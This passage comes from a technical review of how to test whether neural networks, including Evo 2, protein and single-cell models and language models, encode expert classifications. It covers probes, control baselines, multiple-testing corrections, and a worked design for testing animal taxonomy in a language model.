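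Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that further training damages what it is meant to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment with a linear probe on the unchanged model. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the model after further training. A formula fitted to the probe's predictions contained a 1/r² term, along with other terms that are not in Newton's law.

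They attribute the damage partly to narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the experiment on our solar system but not the five formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after training on thousands of systems with varied masses. A correlation of 0.91 leaves at least 17% of the variation unexplained, so the model's encoding of force is fairly rough.

Internò and colleagues make a stronger argument using a case where a method ought to fail. Several networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, so they had presumably not learned its physics. Linear probes for its energy reached correlations of only about 0.2, but further training of the whole network raised this to 0.71. Further training can therefore add knowledge to a network as well as erase it.

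The replies weaken the claim that the orbital model contains nothing like Newtonian force, but they do not show that the model uses a representation of force when it learns a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to test.

### Artificial hierarchies

For sparse autoencoders, researchers can even construct the activations themselves, so they know exactly what those activations contain. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues (2025) used an artificial tree of 20 concepts, adapted from earlier work. It has 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Every concept has a direction, and the directions of parents are perpendicular to those of children. The researchers could vary how similar the directions within a level were.

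When that similarity was low, two common types of autoencoder showed absorption, mixing the directions of children with those of their parents. The Matryoshka type kept the levels apart but made siblings point away from each other, which they did not do in the real tree. Only matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarities within them. At high similarity, it also failed, and eventually kept the levels but not the similarities.

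Absorbed features make matching pursuit less accurate, because it fits each new direction only to what the earlier ones left over. For example, suppose a vector is 3m + 2d, where m stands for "mammal" and d for "dolphin". With the features m and d, matching pursuit removes 3m and then 2d, leaving nothing. With the absorbed features m and m + d, it first picks m + d, which fits best, and removes 2.5(m + d). This leaves 0.5m − 0.5d, and removing 0.5m still leaves −0.5d. Training reduces such errors, so it favours separate features for the parent and the child.

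However, the test suits matching pursuit unusually well, because the test's parents and children are perpendicular and the method looks for perpendicular remainders. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly where concepts are not arranged this way. Although it did best on the artificial tree, it was the only type that produced no hierarchy in Grandien and colleagues' main comparison on CLIP, a real network.

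### From small networks to large ones

This contrast suggests that tests on data with a known structure are better for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method cannot find a tree of 20 concepts built into the data, there is little reason to trust it on 100,000 features of a language model. But a method that succeeds may depend on properties found only in the artificial case.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case for finding a representation. The moves determine the board exactly, and the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking the board directly helps the network with its only task. A language model can predict most sentences about dolphins without representing whether they are mammals. It can also divide up animals in many overlapping ways, whereas the Othello network, with 25 million parameters and 60 possible moves, has only one board to track.

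Small artificial tasks can also hide a network's failure to track the underlying state. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) warns that when a task is small or very regular, a larger model may do well by exploiting shortcuts or memorising much of the problem. Its good results might then disappear on a harder task.

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their force test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict its size at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem even if they had learned the physics. Newer models might also do better.

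A compromise is to teach an invented taxonomy to an existing language model, as Sobotka and colleagues did with their eight made-up names. The tester then knows the correct taxonomy, and the network still has the other knowledge and behavior of a real language model. It would be informative to run the extraction methods on such a model and on a copy trained on the same names with their properties shuffled.

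## Biological models tested against expert-built classifications

Biology has real classifications that a network may never have encountered. A language model that groups dolphins with cows could have learned to do so from sentences about mammals. But a network trained only on DNA has never seen the word "mammal", so if its activations group species as biologists do, the grouping must come from the DNA. Biological models are therefore a cleaner test than language models, as long as nobody gave them the classification in some other form.

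### What each model has seen

Models differ in this respect, and a tester has to check each one.

| Model | What it learns to predict | Contact with expert classifications |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Hidden amino acids in protein sequences | None |
| scGPT | Hidden gene-activity values in single human cells | No tree of cell types |
| Zebrafish network | How accessible a stretch of DNA is in 12 cell types | The cell types, but not how they are related |
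| DNAGPT | DNA sequences and related measurements | Species words |
| Evo 2 | The next letter of DNA | Full lineages, in later training |

Protein models provide the cleanest test. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that many of them learn only by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. DNAGPT provides a less clean test because, according to *An overview of self-supervised deep learning applications to molecular data*, it can receive words such as "Human" or "Bovine" along with the DNA.

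Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a model, also called Evo 2, trained on genomes from all domains of life. In a later phase of training, its developers inserted a tag into bacterial genomes every 131,000 letters, giving the lineage from domain down to species. They did not train Evo 2 to predict the tags, but it could use them to predict the DNA that followed. Training could therefore have encouraged it to link patterns in DNA with biologists' groups, which makes any match with those groups weaker evidence that it learned them from DNA alone. Testing the version saved before this phase would avoid this problem.

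### Distances between species in Evo 2

The best-known result of this kind comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. It compared Evo 2's activations for more than 2,400 bacterial species with the species' evolutionary tree in GTDB, a public genome database. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-day attempt to reproduce the result with 2,458 species, about 2.3% of those in the tree.

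For each species, the researchers ran several 4,000-letter stretches of DNA through Evo 2, covering about 5% of the genome. They averaged the layer 24 activations over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, then over all the stretches, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per species. They compared the distances between these vectors with evolutionary distances, the lengths of the paths between species along the tree's branches.

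The researchers measured distance between species' vectors in three ways. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest route between two species when each species connects only to its 27 nearest neighbours, so the route can follow a curved surface. The third measure used a linear map from 4,096 dimensions to 10, trained so that angles in the smaller space would match evolutionary distances.

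| Distance between vectors | Correlation with evolutionary distance, Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Geodesic | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the trained map | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The gap in the last row is larger than it looks, because the reproduction used the same species for training and scoring, which normally raises a score, while Goodfire tested its map on whole branches of the tree held out of training. The reproduction's researchers suspect the gap comes from their choice of species, which they took from three files of Evo 2's training data and which may overrepresent some lineages.

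The 0.504 is also weak evidence in itself, because the reproduction had fewer species than dimensions. If no species' vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear map can send the species to any positions, including positions that fit a tree with the species shuffled. Only a score on held-out branches, like Goodfire's, can show that the map generalizes.

### Similarity alone yields a tree

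Even a high score on held-out branches could arise simply because related species have similar DNA. Suppose an ancestral genome of 1,000 letters splits into two lineages, and 50 letters change in each. Each lineage then splits into two species, and 20 more letters change in each species. If no position changes twice, sister species differ in 40 letters, and species from different lineages differ in 140. Counting differences is therefore enough to recover the tree. Any network that gives similar vectors to similar inputs would also recover it, possibly even an untrained one.

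Averaging over stretches of the genome removes part of this similarity, because random stretches from two species rarely line up. It does not remove similarity in composition, meaning how often each short string of letters occurs. One changed letter affects at most six overlapping six-letter strings, so their counts also drift apart gradually as species diverge. Several three-letter codes can also specify the same amino acid, and related species tend to prefer the same ones. Goodfire tried to separate relatedness from sequence similarity, but a convincing control must also account for composition.

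Species trees can also be rebuilt from data other than DNA sequences. Gamermann, Montagud and colleagues (2012), in *Phylogenetic tree reconstruction from genome-scale metabolic models*, did this by comparing the networks of chemical reactions in different organisms. Related species are alike in many ways, so a model could reproduce the tree by tracking any of these similarities. GTDB's tree is itself computed from the sequences of certain genes, so it is not independent of the model's input.

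Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) show in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* that composition can be a strong baseline. They compared five DNA models with simple counts of each of the 4,096 possible six-letter strings in a sequence. The 57 tasks included recognising functional elements of the genome: promoters, enhancers and splice sites. The counts beat the activations of the smallest Evo 2 model on 52 tasks, but beat those of another model, NTv3, on only 13.

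They also gave a classifier the counts and the activations together. Scores are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Adding NTv3's activations raised the average score by 0.072 and improved results on 46 tasks, while adding Evo 2's lowered the average by 0.075 and improved results on eight. Evo 2's activations may still be informative, because this type of classifier uses a random selection of its inputs at each step, and weak inputs can crowd out strong ones. A linear map from the counts predicted Evo 2's activations poorly, with a typical R² of 0.17, so they are not simply a copy of the counts. The unexplained variation could reflect the order of the letters, a nonlinear function of the counts, or noise.

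None of these tasks concerned evolutionary distance, and Goodfire's result apparently came from a larger Evo 2 model and an earlier layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the tree comes from composition, but it does make a composition baseline necessary. The reproduction has no such baseline, no untrained network for comparison, and no held-out branches.

Civale and colleagues also used a more direct control, in which they rearranged each sequence while keeping the count of every six-letter string the same. With NTv3, scores fell by 0.079 on average even after they retrained the classifier on the rearranged sequences, so NTv3's activations carry useful information about order. They did not report this test for Evo 2, but it would suit the tree well. If Evo 2's tree still appeared after the rearrangement, composition would be enough to explain it.

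Wu (2026), in *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, trained a separate model, GenomeOcean, on DNA from environmental samples and found a strong linear correspondence between its activations and Evo 2's. This makes it less likely that the structure is peculiar to one model or a product of Evo 2's lineage tags. But both models take DNA as input, so the structure they share could still reflect DNA composition.

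### Protein features and expert annotations

Protein models can be tested for individual concepts. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a protein model and compared their features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark elements such as binding sites along each protein. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with 46 of the model's own neurons. (*From conservation scores to language models*, a review, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2.) Comparing the share of units that match would be fairer than comparing raw counts, because the autoencoders have many more features than a layer has neurons.

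The matching criterion is a version of F1 adapted to annotations that cover whole stretches of a protein. Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that lie inside an annotated element, and recall is the share of annotated elements that contain at least one active position. Suppose a feature is active at 100 positions, 60 of them inside binding sites, and these 60 fall in 9 of the 10 known sites. Then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. A feature that is active only at the start of every site still has full recall. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* applies the same criterion to features of Evo 2.

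As a control, *InterPLM* repeated the analysis on a model with randomised weights. The autoencoders still found features for particular amino acids in this model, so matches to binding sites and other larger elements are better evidence of what training contributed. Of the four claims, the comparison with annotations supports membership, but it treats the annotations as separate labels and does not test relations among them.

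Other studies examine attention, the part of a model that determines how strongly one position in a sequence influences another. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of a protein model's strong attention links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The model has therefore learned something about three-dimensional structure from sequences alone. According to the review, this correlation does not prove that the model uses structure to make its predictions.

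### Blood cells in scGPT

Single-cell models such as scGPT take the activity of each gene in a cell as input. Some of scGPT's 96 attention heads arrange blood cells in an order that resembles their development, with stem cells at one end and mature types such as T cells and monocytes on separate branches. The arrangement also appeared in cells from an independent group of donors, which makes it less likely to be a chance result of searching many combinations of heads and methods.

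Similarity could again explain the result, since cells at neighbouring stages have similar gene activity. This comparison, however, included raw gene activity as a baseline. A small method built from scGPT's attention ordered cells by development better than the baseline did, but raw gene activity or standard methods did better on some measures of sorting cells into types. scGPT therefore seems to improve on raw gene activity for ordering cells by development, while its advantage for sorting them into types is less clear.

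### Controlling false findings across many units

A search through many heads or neurons will find some matches by chance. If 352 units carry no information and each is tested at the usual 5% level, about 18 will pass. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a method that limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false finding.

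The simplest way to do this is to divide the 5% by the number of units, but it works badly when units overlap. If two units detect the same DNA pattern, neither adds anything to the other, and a test of what each contributes beyond the rest of the layer may miss both. CUTTIE therefore tests groups of units:

1. On one sample of data, it arranges the units of a layer in a tree, so that units with similar scores are close together.
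2. On another sample, it takes a group of units and uses the rest of the layer to predict both the group's scores and the outcome of interest. If the errors of the two predictions are correlated, the group carries information that the other units lack.
3. It starts with the whole layer and moves down to smaller groups only when the larger group passes.

A group C in a layer of M units passes if its p-value is at most

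α × |C| / M,

where |C| is the number of units in the group and α is the error rate allowed for the layer. With eight units and an α of 5%, the whole layer faces a threshold of 5%, a group of four 2.5%, a pair 1.25% and a single unit 0.625%.

A group is "empty" if it adds no information. Testing runs from the top down, so the first false finding on any branch must be an empty group with no empty group above it. Such groups cannot overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M and their thresholds to at most α. The chance of any false finding is therefore at most α, provided that the p-values are valid and the tree was fixed before the tests.

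The researchers checked the method on simulated networks in which they knew which units mattered. The rate of false findings stayed near 5%. When they instead picked the units with the highest scores, they included at least one wrong unit in almost every run. Testing each unit on its own also failed when irrelevant patterns tended to occur alongside relevant ones.

### Zebrafish cell types

They then applied CUTTIE to a network that reads 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that DNA is in 12 types of embryonic cell. They used relevance scores instead of activations. These scores estimate how much each unit contributes to the output for each cell type, so a unit qualified only if it was both informative and used by the network. They arranged the 12 cell types in a tree and tested which groups of types each unit helps to tell apart. They divided the permitted error among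 these groups and the five layers, which in theory kept the overall chance of a false finding to 2.5%.

CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units. Most of those in the first layer were specific to one cell type, while units in layers two to four were often shared by several neighbouring types, such as the neural ones. The researchers also compared the DNA patterns that the units detect with a database of 1,019 known motifs, which are short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. Many matches made biological sense, although the network had received no information about motifs. For example, SOX-family motifs appeared in neural cells.

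The network does more than count short strings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with measured accessibility, compared with 0.44 for a model based on counts of those strings. For differences between cell types, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.25.

The agreement with lineage is weaker evidence. The tests used a tree of cell types built by clustering the measured responses, and CUTTIE could assign a unit only to groups in that tree. A unit used for two distant cell types would be assigned to a large group containing both, so the results could hardly reveal units shared by only those two types. Related cell types also have similar accessible DNA, which could lead any accurate network to share units between them. Repeating the tests with the cell types shuffled across the tree would show how much of the pattern the method creates.

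The error guarantee also does not cover the matching of units to motifs. It assumes that the test data played no part in producing the network, but the researchers had used the two test chromosomes to choose which saved version of the network to keep. The 2.5% is therefore not exact, though this probably matters little.

### When the expert list is incomplete

A feature may fail to match an ontology because the ontology is incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one standard database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is slow. In the binding-site example, the feature activated on 40 positions outside any known site, which lowered its precision. If those positions belong to real but unrecorded sites, its precision is perfect and its F1 is at least 0.95 instead of 0.72.

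*InterPLM* found cases where a feature's activity pointed to annotations missing from the database. It also used a language model to describe features, and the descriptions helped predict which proteins would activate a feature, even for features that matched no Swiss-Prot annotation. At least some unmatched features therefore follow a consistent pattern, though that pattern may not be a biological function.

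Trees can also be incomplete because bacteria sometimes pass genes to unrelated species, which a single tree cannot show. If Evo 2 places two distantly related species close together, the placement may be an error, or it may reflect genes that they exchanged.

If every mismatch counted as a discovery, no result could count against the model. One way to separate errors from discoveries is to score the features against an old release of the database, then check the apparent errors against a newer one. If experiments have since confirmed the extra positions the features marked more often than comparable positions chosen at random, the old release was incomplete there. The new entries must come from experiments, because curators also copy annotations between proteins with similar sequences, and a model that tracks similarity would predict the copied entries without representing the function.

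## How to design a test for one ontology

Each study discussed so far lacks a control that another has, but a tester can combine the controls. Suppose the claim is that a language model represents the biological taxonomy of animals, and not merely habitat or word association. Assume the model is open, so the tester can read and edit its activations. Item counts and results in this example are illustrative unless they come from a named work.

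### Stating the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional scenes. A standard analysis found points in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The paper describes similar false discoveries about neural networks. It distinguishes them from the error of measuring one thing and claiming another, such as treating a probe's success as evidence that the network computes the concept.

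The tester should therefore write down which of the four claims they are testing. In this example, the claim is use, meaning that the model relies on a state that groups animals by taxonomic class when it judges which of them share a new bodily property. Membership and relations need separate tests, since a failed edit would otherwise be hard to interpret.

### From axioms to predictions

We can extend the animal ontology with four axioms: every cow is a mammal, every shark is a fish, every fish is an animal, and no fish is a mammal. We can test the axioms claim with questions such as "If all mammals have the hormone T9, do dolphins have it?" T9 is invented, and the ontology implies that the answer is yes.

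A hormone found in cows could be peculiar to them, so knowing that cows have T9 doesn't establish whether dolphins have it. Anyone who knew the taxonomy would still guess that dolphins' hormones are more like those of cows than those of sharks. The main question is therefore: "Cows have the hormone T9, and sharks have the hormone K4 instead. Which do dolphins have?" A model that relies on taxonomy should answer T9, while one that relies on habitat should answer K4. The tester should state the assumption that hormones follow taxonomy, because the tester has added it to the ontology.

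The way people group animals can also depend on the property in question. Rodriguez and colleagues note that people may expect bears and whales to share an artery, but tigers and eagles to share a way of hunting. The tester should therefore also ask about something that depends on habitat, such as which of two waterborne parasites dolphins carry. A model that answers "the cow's" to the hormone question and "the shark's" to the parasite question has both groupings and uses the one that fits the property. If it answers "the cow's" to both, it may be favoring that answer regardless of the property.

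### Conflict items

To separate taxonomy from habitat, the tester needs items that the two group differently. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) applied this idea to models of human vision. If two models classify an image differently, at least one is wrong, and a person's answer can show which. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six networks with people's judgments of faces. On faces chosen to make the networks disagree, one network matched people significantly better than the other five.

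For the taxonomy test, each item has an animal and two possible partners:

| Animal | Partner from the same class | Partner with a similar way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cow | Shark |
| Penguin | Robin | Seal |
| Bat | Horse | Owl |
| Crocodile | Gecko | Hippopotamus |

The tester has to measure word association, because it may not agree with habitat. The dolphin item distinguishes taxonomy from association only if "dolphin" is closer to "shark" than to "cow" in word vectors such as word2vec's. Many texts also state outright that a dolphin is not a fish, so less familiar animals, such as the dugong, make better items. The tester should report results for them separately.

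Using only conflict items would suggest that just one explanation can be right. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, tested two explanations of why part of the brain responds more to some animals than to others. One was how easily people can recognise the thing as an animal by sight, and the other was how much it seems to act with a purpose. They chose images that could be high on one and low on the other, and found that each explained a separate part of the response. A tester can likewise include all four combinations of same or different class and same or different habitat, and estimate how much class and habitat each contribute.

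Conflict items should also stay out of any probe's training data. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) studied objects that look like animals. People readily see these objects as animal-like, but image networks did so only after being trained on such objects. A probe trained on dolphins could similarly learn from its labels that dolphins are an exception.

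### Frequency and spelling

Some names suggest the right answer, as "catfish" does by including "fish", or a wrong one, as "seahorse" and "sea cow" do by including a different animal. The tester should drop these names. The same-class partner should be the more common word in half of the items. Swapping the order of the partners, and which of them has T9, keeps a preference for the first option or for one hormone's name from biasing the overall results.

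Words with several meanings are another problem. Nava and Wyart kept only words with a single meaning among their candidates. A strict version of this rule would exclude "bat" and "seal", but in a question about hormones, these words clearly refer to animals.

Balancing never removes every difference between two words. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, came close to removing every difference between pictures by using "visual anagrams", images that people can see as two very different things although nearly all the simple visual features stay the same. A tester can do something similar for text with an invented name, by introducing "wug" as a kind of whale in one prompt and as a kind of shark in another, then asking the same question about wugs in both.

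### Held-out branches

To test membership, the tester trains a probe on some families and tests it on others, leaving all whales, dolphins and porpoises out of the training set. Otherwise the probe could classify a dolphin by its resemblance to a porpoise it was trained on.

The mix of training animals determines what the result means. If all the training mammals live on land and all the other training animals live in water, the probe can learn either class or habitat. Rodriguez and colleagues trained interventions on ambiguous examples of this kind, in which taxonomy and similarity agreed. The interventions then did substantially worse on pairs where the two disagreed, so they had relied partly on similarity. This shows which distinction is easier to find, but not that the network lacks the other. A second probe, trained on land mammals and land birds, can test for taxonomy separately because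 habitat doesn't distinguish the two groups.

The tester also has to choose a layer and other settings without using the test animals. Sakata and colleagues set aside part of their training branches for this purpose, refitted their maps with the chosen settings, and only then used the test branches.

To test relations, the tester can fit a map from animals to their classes using birds and reptiles, then apply it to dolphins. The candidate answers should include "sea animal" as well as "mammal" and "fish". The map should take "dolphin" to "mammal", but not "mammal" to "dolphin" or "dolphin" to "fish". If it treats these pairs alike, it captures relatedness rather than the is-a relation.

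### Baselines and control ontologies

The first baseline is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes on BERT, and on 100 copies of it with random weights, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer.

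In another of its experiments, only the layers above the word vectors were randomised, and the word vectors kept their trained values. Probes predicted the location of places with an R² of about 0.45 from the word vectors alone and about 0.38 from the last random layer. Probes on the trained model did clearly better only in its final layers. For animals, a fully random network shows how much spelling and word identity contribute. To see what the trained layers add, the trained model can be compared with a copy that keeps its word vectors but has random layers above them.

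Plain word embeddings are a separate baseline. Nava and Wyart found hierarchical geometry in word2vec, so the tester should run the same probe and conflict items on word2vec vectors. Suppose the language model gets 45 of 60 conflict items right and word2vec gets 33. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions are often hard for both. Suppose the language model alone gets 18 items right and word2vec alone gets 6. If the items are independent and each model were equally likely to be the one that is right on these 24, a split at least this favourable to the language model would occur about 1% of the time.

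Control ontologies test whether the result depends on the real taxonomy or would be the same with any tree. The first control keeps the tree's shape but shuffles the labels, and it requires retraining the probe on the shuffled labels, as in measurements of selectivity.

The shuffle should reassign whole families to classes, not single species. Shuffling single species could put one dolphin species with birds and another with reptiles, which separates close relatives as well as changing the classes. Moving whole families changes the classes but keeps those relatives together. With 12 families in three classes of four, there are 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650 possible assignments. When whole families are held out, both kinds of shuffle should give scores near chance on average. But scores vary more when families move together, because members of a family tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together.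 The real score has to stand out from that wider spread.

If we try B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real ontology) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles, 12 of which match or beat the real score, p is 13/1,000, or 1.3%.

The second control is a rival tree with the same shape that sorts the same families by habitat. It is harder to outscore than a random tree because habitat is a sensible grouping that a model may well encode. If both trees score well, the model probably encodes both, and the conflict items and edits have to show which one it uses for hormones.

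### Editing one link

The tester next changes the class in the model's vector for "dolphin" from mammal to fish and repeats the questions. A separate edit changes the habitat from sea to land. Together they make a stricter test than either would alone:

| Edit to "dolphin" | Which hormone? | Where do dolphins live? |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal to fish | Changes from the cow's to the shark's | Stays the same |
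| Sea to land | Stays the same | Changes from sea to land |
| Random direction of the same size | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The model should still call the dolphin an animal after all three edits.

The random edit matters because an effect that seems specific to one change may also occur with other changes. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) measured how changing a digit affected a model's internal states, then made unrelated changes for comparison. Swapping a word had 89% as much effect as changing a digit, and adding noise had 107% as much, so the measured effect was not specific to digits.

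A weak edit passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. In Sakata and colleagues' tests on locations, directions made by simple averaging preserved answers best (86% to 87%) but produced the required changes least often (12% to 35%). The tester should therefore count an item as a success only if the answer that should change does and the others stay the same. If an edit makes the required change in 60% of items and preserves the other answers in 85%, the share of items in which it does both could be anywhere from 45% to 60%.

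### Counting conflict items

With 60 independent conflict items and two options each, a model that guesses will give 30 taxonomic answers on average. It will give 37 or more 4.6% of the time and 36 or more 7.8% of the time, so 37 is the lowest score that passes at the usual 5% level. A model with a 75% chance of choosing the taxonomic answer on each item will almost always pass, while one with a 60% chance will fail slightly more than half the time.

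But the items are rarely independent. Suppose the 60 items consist of 12 families with five animals each. If the model has learned that whales and dolphins are mammals, it will probably get all five of them right, and these five answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for this, the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of items per family and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same family. With n = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 60 items are worth only 20 independent ones. In the extreme case, each family is a single coin flip worth five items, and a guessing model will reach 37 about 19% of the time.

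On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large. But the usual correction becomes unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* puts the minimum at about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

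A permutation test avoids these approximations. For each family, the tester subtracts the number of rival answers from the number of taxonomic ones. If the model has no preference between the two partners, swapping the labels "taxonomic" and "rival" for a whole family, which flips the sign of its difference, would give an equally likely result. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes this method of flipping all the signs in a block, here a family, at once. Twelve families allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of flips, and the p-value is the share of them whose total is at least as high as the observed one.

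Here are two ways to get 37 out of 60:

| | Evenly spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per family | 3 of 5 in eleven families, 4 of 5 in one | 5 of 5 in seven families, 2 of 5 in one, none in four |
| Taxonomic minus rival answers | +14 | +14 |
| Flips that reach +14 | 1 of 4,096 | 1,124 of 4,096 |
| p-value | 0.02% | 27% |

The simple count gives both results a p-value of 4.6%, but the permutation test shows that the first is strong evidence of a general preference, while the second could easily be due to chance in a few families.

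The number of families limits how small the p-value can be. With four families there are only 16 combinations, so the p-value can never fall below 6.25%, however many animals each family has. Families must also be independent of one another, so "cow" should not be the partner in several of them. If families in the same class also tend to agree, the tester needs larger blocks. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to blocks within blocks, such as species within families within orders. The test may then swap two branches only if they have the same size and internal structure.

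### Pass marks set in advance

Publishing the pass marks before the run prevents the tester from trying different layers, prompts and scores until something passes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a numerical mark set in advance has failed in a specific way, and that the researcher cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, set a criterion in advance for each of its four hypotheses. One criterion required a significant result in all nine training conditions.

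For the taxonomy test, the marks might be:

- Answers: at least 65% taxonomic on the conflict items, with a permutation p-value below 5%.
- Activations: a higher score than word2vec, the habitat tree and at least 95% of the shuffled trees.
- Edits: joint success at least 30 percentage points above random edits.

The plan should either name one layer, chosen using the training branches, or use a method that controls the error rate across all the layers and units searched.

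Ideas that arise after preregistration are still worth testing if the report labels them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* marks each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, post hoc or pilot. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists the outcome of every preregistered prediction, including the failures, and reports the size of any clear trend that did not meet its preregistered criterion.

### Multiple parents and vague concepts

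Unlike a zoological tree, many ontologies give some concepts more than one parent. In WordNet, a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal. Sakata and colleagues used only hierarchies with single parents. Nava and Wyart turned WordNet into a tree by choosing the parents that put each word as deep as possible. This discards correct links, so a model that placed dogs with domestic animals could be marked wrong. It is better to test each link with its own yes-or-no question and its own probe. Editing one parent link should then leave the other in place. Shuffled ontologies should keep the number of parents per concept.

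Vague concepts need a different test. A goldfish is fairly clearly a pet, but a hen in the garden is a borderline case. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) reviews evidence that people confirm category membership faster for typical members and more readily extend new facts from them to other members. A dolphin is as much a mammal as a cow is, so if typicality affects the model's answers about "mammal", that counts against the axioms claim. For "pet", a graded answer may be correct, so the tester can ask people to classify each animal and check whether the model's probability of "yes" follows the share of people who say yes. Disjointness axioms make sense only for the clear cases.

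### Closed models

Outsiders cannot read or edit the activations of a closed model, so they can test only its answers. The conflict items, the invented properties and the permutation test still work. If the company provides the probabilities of the next word-piece, Miller recommends using them instead of sampled answers, which removes the noise from sampling. Otherwise, the tester can ask each question several times and average the results, but the repeats do not count as new items.

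Results from an open model may not hold for a closed one. Even within the Llama 3 family, Sakata and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored 4 to 5 percentage points lower than the base models on reading parents and 7 to 10 points lower on steering. To support a stronger claim about a closed model, the developer's staff or auditors with access would have to run the internal tests.

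### Negative results and failed searches

A low score can mean that the taxonomy is absent or that the method missed it. To tell these apart, the tester can teach the same model a small invented taxonomy, as Sobotka and colleagues did. If the method misses that too, its low score on real animals is only weak evidence that the model lacks their taxonomy. Finding the invented taxonomy makes the low score stronger evidence but not conclusive, because the model may store newly taught facts differently.

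The test also needs enough items to give a precise result. A model that scores 30 out of 60 on independent items may be guessing, or it may favour taxonomy 60% of the time, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes nearly 400 independent items.

The analysis can also hide a structure. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks by the similarities among their internal states. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features, because the simple features dominated the comparison. Habitat or word frequency could mask a taxonomy in the same way. A more flexible probe does not always help, because it needs more data. In one of Sakata and colleagues'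 comparisons, a nonlinear network found the right parent 34% of the time, while their linear map found it 75% of the time.

### What each pattern of results supports

In the table, each claim covers only the model, animals and prompts that the tester used.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it licenses |
|---|---|
| Taxonomic answers on conflict items, with no access to activations | The model's answers about new bodily properties follow taxonomy more than habitat or association |
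| The probe beats guessing but not the untrained network | The input carries the information, but there is no evidence that training added any |
| The probe beats the untrained network but not word2vec | The model encodes class information, but perhaps only what word association provides |
| The probe beats both but puts dolphins with sharks | The model encodes something that usually goes with taxonomy, such as habitat |
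| The probe also passes the conflict items and beats both control ontologies | Membership: the model encodes the tested classes |
| The map from animals to classes works on new branches and rejects reversed and disjoint pairs | Relations: the model encodes the tested is-a links |
| Taxonomy and habitat are both readable, but only habitat edits change the hormone answer | The model encodes both groupings and uses habitat for this task |
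| Class edits change the hormone answer but not the habitat answer, and habitat edits do the reverse | Use: the model uses taxonomic class to judge bodily properties |
| In addition, answers about new properties obey inheritance and disjointness, before and after edits | Axioms: the model's inferences respect the tested rules |
| All tests fail, but the method finds the invented taxonomy and the confidence intervals are narrow | A negative result: the model probably has no taxonomy of the kind the method can detect, or only a weak one |
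| All tests fail, and the method also misses the invented taxonomy | None, because the search failed |
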